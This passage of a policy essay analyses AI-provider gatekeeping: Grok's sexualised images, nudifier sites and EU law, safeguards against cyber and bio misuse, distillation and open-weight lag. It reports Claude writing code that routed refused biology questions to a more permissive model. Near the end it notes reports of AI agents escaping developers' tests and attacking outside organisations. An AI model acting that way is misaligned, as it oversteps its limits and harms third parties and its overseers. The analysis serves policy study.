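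*UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, October 2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when users told it that the subjects had not consented. The article gives no date for the tests, so they may have involved an earlier version of the tool.

A test of this kind shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often. Even if Grok had refused 95 percent of the requests it used to accept, a persistent reporter would still have obtained an image. CCDH's sample ends on January 9, the day of the first restriction, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the following weeks. The "bunny suit" study used a random sample of Grok's interactions on X, but it was designed to measure how common the images were, what kinds users obtained and whom they targeted, not the effect of the restrictions.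 X could measure that effect from its own records.

### Other places to undress a photograph

Nobody has measured displacement either. Some of the people Grok refused may have gone to "nudifiers", websites built to remove the clothes from people in photographs. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the leading nudifiers drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, or about 1.2 million a day. At its peak, Grok was making about 270,000 sexualised images a day. Visits and images are not directly comparable, but these sites could have absorbed many of Grok's former users.

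The sites were also easy to use. Indicator, the publication that ran the analysis, tried ten sites with a realistic picture of a fictional woman or man, to avoid abusing a real person's photograph. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began generating a nude version without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

One month's traffic to nudifier sites can't show whether anyone moved there from Grok. Monthly figures since late 2025 could, if visits jumped in the second half of January. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that requests for fakes on 4chan rose after MrDeepfakes closed, but Grok's users may have behaved differently. Many were presumably casual users who would not have looked for a nudifier if X had not offered one. British viewers who lost dozens of pirate sites at once often gave up searching, and someone with a passing impulse to humiliate a stranger may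 give up sooner.

A nudifier also replaces only part of what Grok offered. Grok's picture appeared in the conversation on X, where the other participants, possibly including the woman herself, could see it. Someone who uses a nudifier has to post the result under their own account, and X can then remove it. Even if most blocked users found another tool, the restrictions probably prevented some of the public harassment.

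### An unusually easy case for a gatekeeper

Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability fit this episode better than any earlier one. The police could not have pursued the people behind millions of images. Most victims were bystanders who could not protect themselves by leaving X. The companies could easily detect the misuse from the requests.

The proportions also favoured filtering. Lawful uses vastly outnumbered misuse in the earlier worked example, but on X in early January, sexualised images outnumbered all others by almost two to one. Suppose a crude filter had stopped 90 percent of the sexualised images and 10 percent of the rest. It would have blocked 2.7 million sexualised images and 160,000 others, so only about 6 percent of its refusals would have been mistakes. Some of the 2.7 million would have been edits that the person pictured wanted, but being unable to change your own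 swimsuit in a holiday photograph is a very small loss.

X was quick to announce the block on edits, doing so 16 days after it launched the feature. It has not said what the change cost, but it had added the feature for everyone in a day, so it could also withdraw it.

The companies had too little interest in using this power. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). An outside estimate put Grok's users at 83.5 million a month by the end of that year. Vergnolle argues that the safeguards were missing because the company had put speed, edginess and market value first. She cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. That is only a suspicion, but a provider can neglect people who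 aren't its customers without such a motive.

British law already required X to prevent this. Its duties on illegal content, which cover intimate image abuse, had applied for nine months when the feature appeared. The threat of a large fine did not stop the launch, but it may have led X to back down sooner. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12, two days before the block on edits. But victims, newspapers and other governments were protesting in the same fortnight, and the dates alone can't show which pressure led the company to act.

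### Ofcom, the Commission and the courts

Ofcom's case was still open at its last update, on October 14, 2026. Ofcom had found that some users who had not proved their age could see pornography on X, a problem X corrected immediately (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom then set aside its questions about protecting children from pornography to concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet issued the provisional decision on illegal content that must come before a final one.

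Ofcom has tested the tool itself. In February it announced an audit of X and Grok using accounts and devices it controls, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The October update does not say how often Grok complied with improper requests.

If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can also ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from the platform, or to make internet providers block it. Blocking X would cut off millions of lawful users to stop one feature, and Ofcom has said the law sets a high bar for such orders.

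The British duties also have a gap, which Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains. The Act covers what users share with one another and what they find through a search. It generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic, and then the main requirement is an age check. Ofcom could therefore investigate the spread of Grok's images on X but not the creation of illegal images in the separate app, where reporters had most easily got round the January restrictions.

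Other British rules fill part of the gap. On February 3, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation that covers xAI as well as X. It is examining whether the companies had proper safeguards against using people's personal data to make harmful images. On February 6, it became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. The offence applies wherever the image is made, but the person liable is the user, who is the hardest to reach.

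The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation was still unresolved on December 3. By then X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid the duty by leaving its riskiest product out of the report.

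Private claimants have also sued xAI. Vergnolle refers to a complaint that accuses the company of failing to adopt "industry-standard guardrails", and to an accusation that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. Neither accusation has been proven. The first resembles Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence. It would be easier to establish here than in most AI cases if competitors were already refusing the same requests, because a court would not have to work out for itself how careful a provider should be.

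### The EU's ban on nudifiers

In response, the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in July, amending the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Since December 2, 2026, the regulation has prohibited AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

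A provider breaks the rule if it intends the system to make such material, as with a nudifier. It also breaks the rule if it has no reasonable and adequate safeguards and anyone could foresee the system making such material repeatedly, without significant technical modification. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, filtering requests and results, and acting on reports of misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

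This is close to the negligence rule that Hamdani preferred for web hosts, and it should likewise give providers less reason to refuse every picture of a person. Providers must still correct failures that they observe or that others report. A provider that knew about the tests of Grok and did not fix the fault would have a weak defense.

The ban would not have covered everything Grok did in January. The regulation excludes partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts stay hidden, so an ordinary bikini edit is lawful under it, however humiliating the woman finds it. X's rule of January 14 is stricter on this point. Lawmakers drew the narrower line because a wider ban could have caught harmless products, such as apps for trying on clothes. But this leaves bikini edits, a common request during the Grok episode, to platforms' own policies and other laws.

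Enforcement had barely begun when the ban took effect. Nine of the ten most visited nudifiers were still accessible from Germany and Italy that morning, although the sites' operators had known about the ban since July. The tenth, subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". These observations cover only the first day, which is too early to judge the law.

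As with the cigarette sellers, regulators can fine a large company with offices in Europe, but a small site abroad can ignore their letters. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in deepfake pornography or in connection with it. They point out that the EU's strictest platform duties apply to the largest services, although most of this harm occurs on small, often offshore ones. They want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to have duties as well.

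Regulators can reach those companies. Mantzarlis found that the nudifiers depended on mainstream suppliers such as Cloudflare and Google, and the Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are keeping such tools from spreading. The models are harder to control. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the label is accurate, Alibaba can't withdraw the copies already in circulation. Under the regulation, what a provider can reasonably do to correct misuse depends on how it released the system.

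Regulators will also have trouble checking whether a site's safeguards work. Most of the nudifiers only ask users to tick a box to confirm that the person in the photograph has consented. A site could claim that it blocks pictures of real people and accepts only artificial ones. Testing it with an artificial picture would not disprove that claim, and testing it with a stranger's photograph would repeat the abuse. Indicator proposes that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or set up a legally protected way to test them with donated photographs.

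## Frontier models, and misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons

The purpose of a request about hacking or biology is often unclear, unlike that of a request to undress a stranger in a photograph. A virologist who asks how a virus evades the immune system may be working on a vaccine or a weapon. A provider that refuses too readily can hold up medical research or keep a company from finding the holes in its own network, but answering too readily could help someone break into that network or, at worst, start an epidemic.

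Companies that supply frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, use several controls to prevent misuse. These controls stop some misuse and make other misuse harder. But someone who gets a refusal can try an older model, another company's model or, a few months later, an open-weight model of similar ability.

### Controls on a hosted model

A provider's usage policy is a contract that lists what customers may not do with its models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different restrictions. Harassment appeared in 26 of the policies and weapons in only seven, although broader bans on illegal uses may have covered weapons too. A policy gives the provider grounds to close an account, but it doesn't prevent misuse by itself, and Klyman found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced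 theirs.

Providers also train their models to refuse certain requests. Many add classifiers, which are separate programs that read the request, the answer or both, and stop the exchange if it falls into a forbidden category. The provider can adjust a classifier without retraining the model. Google uses both methods for its Gemini models and also disables malicious accounts.

Account monitoring can reveal misuse that isn't apparent from a single request. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that follows up leads from automatic detection, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, tries to identify who is behind the activity, and bans the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of a customer who was obtaining goods for Russian government and defence buyers despite European trade controls. Each request, such as a price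 enquiry or a search for a supplier, seemed ordinary, and only the whole series showed what the customer was doing.

Identity checks require lawful users to give up some privacy, so a provider may reserve them for suspicious accounts. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity if their account shows signs of resale or of use from a country the company doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans those who fail.

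With vetted access, a provider offers a model or an ability only to customers it has checked, such as a security firm or a university laboratory. Anthropic doesn't offer its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models to the general public, and its best publicly available model, Fable, has stricter controls on hacking and biology than its older models. Checking who sent a request is easier than judging what the request is for, but someone who works for a respectable employer may still intend harm.

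### What the companies caught

Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) appeared in February and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in May. The table shows how far five of the operations got and whether the people behind them used other AI models.

| Reported by | Operation | How far it got | Other AI models |
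| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Theft and extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company | None mentioned |
| Anthropic | One activist's attacks on European political parties, media and think tanks | The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Checked findings from several models |
| Anthropic | A grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous | A classifier blocked the requests, but the research continued | A competitor's model received requests that Claude would refuse |
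| OpenAI | A covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but it apparently went ahead | The user described wider use of open-weight models |
| Google | A planned mass attack through an unknown software flaw | Google found the attack program and may have prevented its use | An AI model, probably not Gemini |

Hackers had often succeeded before Anthropic closed their accounts. In one case, the ShinyHunters affiliates took about three hours to get from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. Only a refusal or a classifier could have prevented this, because both act during the conversation. An investigator who reviews the account the next morning is too late to stop such a theft, but closing the account can still protect later victims.

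Google acted earlier. Its researchers found the criminals' attack program, though not through a Gemini account, and concluded from the style of the code that an AI model had helped to produce it. They then worked with the maker of the vulnerable software to disclose the flaw. This kind of research can catch misuse of any company's model, including open-weight models.

Many people who misuse AI models use more than one provider. Google found a China-linked group that pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that the people OpenAI banned increasingly seemed to use several models. A Chinese studio that ran fake dating apps used Claude for conversations totalling about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and used other companies' models for suggested replies and pictures. A ban by one company removes only part of such an operation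 unless that company tells the other providers, as Anthropic did in the studio's case.

These reports cover only what the companies caught, and Anthropic says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones. An earlier Anthropic analysis covered 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. According to Mishcon's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 percent of them had used AI to write malware or other tools for attacks. That figure doesn't measure how many attackers Anthropic missed, or how many ran an open-weight model privately.

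Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models. Stricter controls may have sent hackers elsewhere, or the hackers who used those models may have been better at avoiding detection.

### How often filters err

A filter should be judged by how much misuse it blocks and how many lawful requests it refuses. Anthropic researchers measured both in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes filters trained using a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. They tested a model with and without the filters on 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get past its safeguards. The model failed to stop 86 percent of the prompts without the filters and 4.4 percent with them. The filters also refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused only 0.05 percent.

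These are a company's tests of its own filters, and a determined attacker may get past them more often than the artificial prompts did. Even if the figures hold in practice, most of the requests such a filter blocks could be lawful.

Suppose a provider receives 20 million requests in a day and 200 of them seek serious help with a biological weapon. A filter that catches 95 percent of the misuse and wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of everything else produces these results:

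| | Requests | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 200 | 190 |
| Lawful use | 19,999,800 | About 10,000 |
| All | 20,000,000 | About 10,190 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the blocks are correct. Correct blocks would outnumber mistaken ones only if the filter refused fewer than one lawful request in about 105,000. These volumes are invented, and the true amount of misuse is unknown, but misuse would have to be about 50 times more common for half the blocks to be correct.

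The provider could send the blocked requests to a slower and more expensive second check. If that check released 95 percent of the lawful requests and 10 percent of the dangerous ones, about 500 lawful requests and 171 dangerous ones would remain blocked. Lawful users would be much better off, though most blocks would still be mistakes.

An error rate averaged over all traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. Few people who ask for recipes or spreadsheet help will ever trigger a biology filter. If biology researchers send 1 percent of the requests in this example and receive nearly all the wrongful blocks, the filter wrongly blocks about 5 percent of their requests. A researcher who sends 40 requests a day would get about two wrongful refusals a day, even though the provider could truthfully report an error rate of 0.05 percent. Klyman warned that scrupulous enforcement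 of usage policies can keep researchers out and limit beneficial uses.

Under the cost-benefit test used earlier, even this error rate may be acceptable for biological weapons. It would be much harder to defend for ordinary computer security questions, where the harm per request is usually smaller and more lawful users need the answers.

Anthropic's filters also let some worrying research through, because they are designed to stop novices from making known biological weapons, not to judge specialised work by trained scientists. In one case, a researcher at a state-associated laboratory used Claude to draft a complete application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour, and the classifier did not intervene. The project was meant to weaken a virus, but its findings could also help someone preserve or strengthen one.

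Two other researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms, mostly with stated medical aims. Again, the classifier largely did not intervene. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in these cases intended harm. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A stricter classifier would have refused the ordinary science as well. Anthropic concludes that vetted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. The cases partly support that conclusion, because an expert's requests can look the same whether the aim is a medicine or a weapon. But a government that runs a secret weapons programme can also give its scientists respectable jobs. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet programme believed their work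 was basic or defensive. Vetting would correctly identify such people but miss the purpose of their work.

### Older models and rival companies

Some users whom Anthropic's filters blocked switched to another Anthropic model. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic says its classifiers block such work on stronger models. It judged that these two gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

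By that account, the filters greatly reduced what the researcher gained from AI but did not end the research. The company is judging its own filters, though its estimate fits the models' limited abilities. The estimate also suggests that a provider can leave an old model lightly guarded if the model is too weak to help much, which spares lawful users some refusals.

In the less encouraging chikungunya case, the application came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic does not offer service. The platform's developers knew that their customers disliked refusals, so they routed the questions Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Claude later wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to other models, because the developers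 presented the task as a remedy for excessive refusals.

If the competitor's model was about as good, Anthropic's filter hardly hindered these scientists. A duty on all the leading hosted providers would remove the option of switching to a competitor, and a careful company would no longer have to fear losing customers to a less careful one. But scientists whose work is harmless would also lose that option. If every provider used similar filters, someone wrongly refused by one would probably be refused by the rest.

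### How far open-weight models trail

Because a duty on hosted providers doesn't reach open-weight models, its protection against a particular ability lasts, at most, until those models catch up.

In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks of varying difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. From these two comparisons, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

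AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because the test used few networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the result may slightly understate their abilities. Price won't deter many attackers, since a long run on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the two Opus models.

Suppose hosted models become able to break into a certain kind of network in January, and open-weight models trail by six months. If hosted providers refuse to help with such attacks, most attackers have to wait until July, when open-weight models catch up. By then hosted models will have newer abilities, which the duty can keep from most attackers for another six months. Attackers who rely on open weights eventually get each ability, but they stay about six months behind for as long as the gap lasts.

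Whether a six-month lag is enough depends on how fast defenders work. If a software maker needs two months to find and fix the flaws that a new model can exploit, and its customers need three more to install the update, they finish a month before the open-weight model arrives. With a four-month lag, they would finish a month after it arrives.

Each month of delay matters more the faster models improve. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, if the best hosted model can complete tasks that take an expert ten hours, an open-weight model four to seven months behind can complete tasks that take roughly three and a half to five and a half hours.

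Even a small difference in skill can decide whether an attack works. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and planted no way in, so a model had to discover one. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

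OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest network on all 12 attempts, without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. A few months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, although The Decoder had reported that it could nearly complete AISI's older 32-step attack.

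*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest successful attack on a simulated network took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. An attacker with a similar model without safeguards could afford to try hundreds of companies. However, the simulation had no security staff to notice an intruder, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so success against a well-defended company would be less certain.

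GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar hacking ability would arrive between March and June 2027, and one that matched the older GPT-6 Astra could arrive sooner. AISI cautions that its July estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps that hosted models made in 2026, so they may take longer this time. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

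AISI's estimates concern hacking only, and it warns against applying them to other abilities. A similar delay would probably help less against biological weapons, because a software company can release a patch overnight, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and give to everyone. Someone planning an epidemic can also wait for a better open-weight model, whereas a hacker who waits may find that the victim has patched the flaw. The case for a duty in biology depends more on the people who would never get past the hosted model's refusal, and on the extreme harm that even one of them might do.

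### Distillation

A developer can narrow the lag by copying a stronger model. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a capable "teacher" model, records the answers, and trains its own "student" model to imitate them. The student can pick up ways of reasoning that would otherwise have taken much more time, money and computing power to develop. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to rivals secretly distilling its models through false accounts on a very large scale.

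Anthropic says it has detected such campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies since February 2026. The table gives its figures for five of them. The daily averages assume that each campaign ran throughout the period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Daily average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
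| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Several of these companies publish the weights of leading models, so anyone may be able to download a model trained on Claude's outputs. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to that model. Anthropic also reports that, in its own research, copying a frontier model's general reasoning helped a student model towards dangerous biological and cyber abilities, even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects.

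Anthropic competes with all five companies and has a commercial reason to portray their progress as theft. Its counts also measure the volume of their requests, not how much their models improved. Moonshot first used some of the exchanges to serve customers, forwarding their requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own model's work. Chinese laboratories are not the only ones to attempt distillation. Google (2026) described frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models' capabilities. These accounts make it likely that distillation shortens the lag, but they do not make clear by how much.

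One episode suggests that safeguards against hacking can also slow distillation. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was still about as far behind on hacking as its predecessor. We would expect this if the safeguards had helped, though many other things also affect a model's skill.

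This was another case of displacement, this time by a developer rather than an attacker. An attacker who switches to a weaker model limits only one operation, but a developer who has to train on the outputs of a weaker teacher model may produce a weaker model for everyone who later downloads it. A duty on hosted providers to detect large-scale copying could therefore lengthen the delay that their other safeguards provide. The duty would work best if it covered all hosted providers, since Zhipu needed only one less protected teacher.

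Measures against copying also burden lawful customers. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes it harder for customers to check how it reached an answer. Anthropic has also stopped developers with new accounts from editing earlier parts of some conversations, which they might want to do for ordinary reasons such as correcting a mistake.

### Safeguards for open weights

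Tse and colleagues rated filtering the training data among the most durable safeguards for open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help with biological weapons. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects, but they could still use dangerous information included in a request.

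The result is promising because the filter leaves most lawful users unaffected. A shopkeeper who uses the model to write adverts loses nothing if it performs poorly on virology. Vaccine researchers are affected, but they could use a hosted model with vetted access. But the tests used small models, and a much larger one may be able to reconstruct more of what the filter removed.

Filtering training data is harder to apply to hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it, and programming is one of the main things people want from open-weight models. Distillation also complicates filtering. If a developer removes dangerous biology from its training data but trains its model on a stronger model's reasoning, the model may gain some of the ability the developer tried to leave out.

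A staged release, such as Z.AI's for GLM-5.3, can help defend against hacking because defenders get the model before attackers do. Nobody has to judge individual requests, and lawful users only have to wait. But it requires the developer's cooperation, and a company in a close race may not want to wait while a competitor publishes. AISI thinks combining several measures could meaningfully reduce the risk of open weights, although none guarantees safety.

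### Who can use the delay

The argument for a duty on hosted providers is that a few months' delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with better models than most attackers have. But defenders can do this only if providers let the models answer their questions. If a filter blocks a hospital's security team as well as extortionists, much of the delay is wasted. The argument therefore depends on providers giving vetted defenders access, especially to models like GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI has given its "Critical" cyber rating. OpenAI reserves that rating for systems that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

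The opposing argument is that lawful users will put up with the refusals while capable attackers switch to other models. The planners of the Takaichi campaign went ahead without ChatGPT after only about two weeks, and the user involved also described teams that ran open-weight models on their own computers. But propaganda doesn't require the best model, and the parts of the campaign OpenAI could find attracted almost no attention, so the episode is weak evidence of what a more dangerous group would lose by switching.

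Hackers seem to value hosted models more than open-weight ones. The activist who attacked European parties ran a month-long campaign on stolen access to Claude. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) also reports thefts of access to paid AI services. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. Hackers probably wouldn't go to this trouble if a free open-weight model served them as well. Convenience may explain some of this preference, since a thief doesn't have to pay the bill or set up expensive computers.

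Some people misuse a hosted model even when they have a good alternative. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT for propaganda although capable Chinese models were freely available. OpenAI could not determine why they chose ChatGPT. Misusers who stay with a hosted provider leave evidence that investigators can use, and investigators would lose it if all misusers were driven to private models.

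How much harm a safety duty can prevent also depends on who the attackers are. Skilled hackers could carry out attacks before AI, and they know how to run an open-weight model, so a refusal would only delay them. But Anthropic found lone criminals and activists carrying out attacks that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. These attackers depend on the model, so a refusal can stop them. As more attackers come to rely on AI for their skill, a duty on hosted providers can prevent more harm, provided that open-weight models are still too weak to replace the hosted ones.

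The evidence therefore favours strict controls on the newest and most dangerous abilities, with vetted access for people who need them, over similar controls on everything related to security or biology. There is little point in refusing to provide an older ability that anyone can get by downloading an open-weight model, because the refusal burdens lawful customers and attackers can easily switch to that model. This approach would require providers to relax their filters as open-weight models catch up, which a company afraid of liability has little reason to do.

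Vetting will leave out some of the people who could use the delay best. A large bank can easily prove that it has a security department, but a volunteer who maintains free software that thousands of companies rely on may have no employer to vouch for the work, and may live in a country the provider doesn't serve. Each extra person with access also adds an account that criminals could steal, and Anthropic reports that criminals already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and vetted access programmes.

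## The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose model providers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google adopted most of their controls on hacking and biological misuse voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act makes some such controls compulsory for companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, which enforces them, has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. The Act puts most of the duties now in force on model providers rather than on the companies that adapt and use the models.

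### Which models have which duties

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sort models mainly by training compute, the number of calculations used to train them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate either language or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, however much compute its training used.

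The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is among the most advanced and therefore carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm on a large scale. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which may be before training ends. To avoid the extra duties, the provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it can't rely on the model's safeguards, because the Commission wants those tested and maintained. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

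| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy on copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
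| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

The duties on ordinary models are mostly about information, and none of them requires a provider to refuse a customer. Only the duties on systemic-risk models resemble gatekeeping. (The ban on nudifiers is separate and applies to systems of any size.)

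To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and pass on the model without paying. Licences that forbid commercial use, or that require companies with many users to buy a separate licence, don't qualify. The developer may still prohibit particularly dangerous uses. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of a very large open-weight model has the same duties as OpenAI.

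Distillation may let some capable models stay below the threshold. Under the guidelines, a model's total includes the calculations a stronger model performs to generate private training data for it, but not those used to train the stronger model. A model developed with 5 × 10²⁴ calculations in total to imitate one trained with 10²⁶ might have many of the same dangerous abilities, but it would be under the threshold, so the extra duties would apply only if the Commission designated it.

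### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties on systemic-risk models in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Providers that follow the Code's safety and security chapter decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test each model for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

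Gardhouse and colleagues found that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. Much of what the EU asks of providers as gatekeepers is therefore in a document they don't have to sign. When the Code came out in 2025, Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the same legal duties. It has to show in some other way that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. If a company signs, the Commission focuses on whether it follows the Code, and may reduce a fine if it does.

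This is close to Hamdani's suggestion that a regulator should define reasonable care. But providers can be fined for doing too little about risk and not for refusing lawful users, so a provider worried about fines still has some reason to refuse too much.

The main weakness is that regulators rely on what providers tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They also argue that the EU needs the means to check claims about compute and test results.

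### Four months of enforcement

The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. A recall would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving a misleading answer to a request for information.

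The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received them, mostly companies that had not been in informal contact with the office.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the escape of models from their developers' own tests as the first serious test of the rules. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission has asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards.

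In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It has not announced a fine or a recall under these rules.

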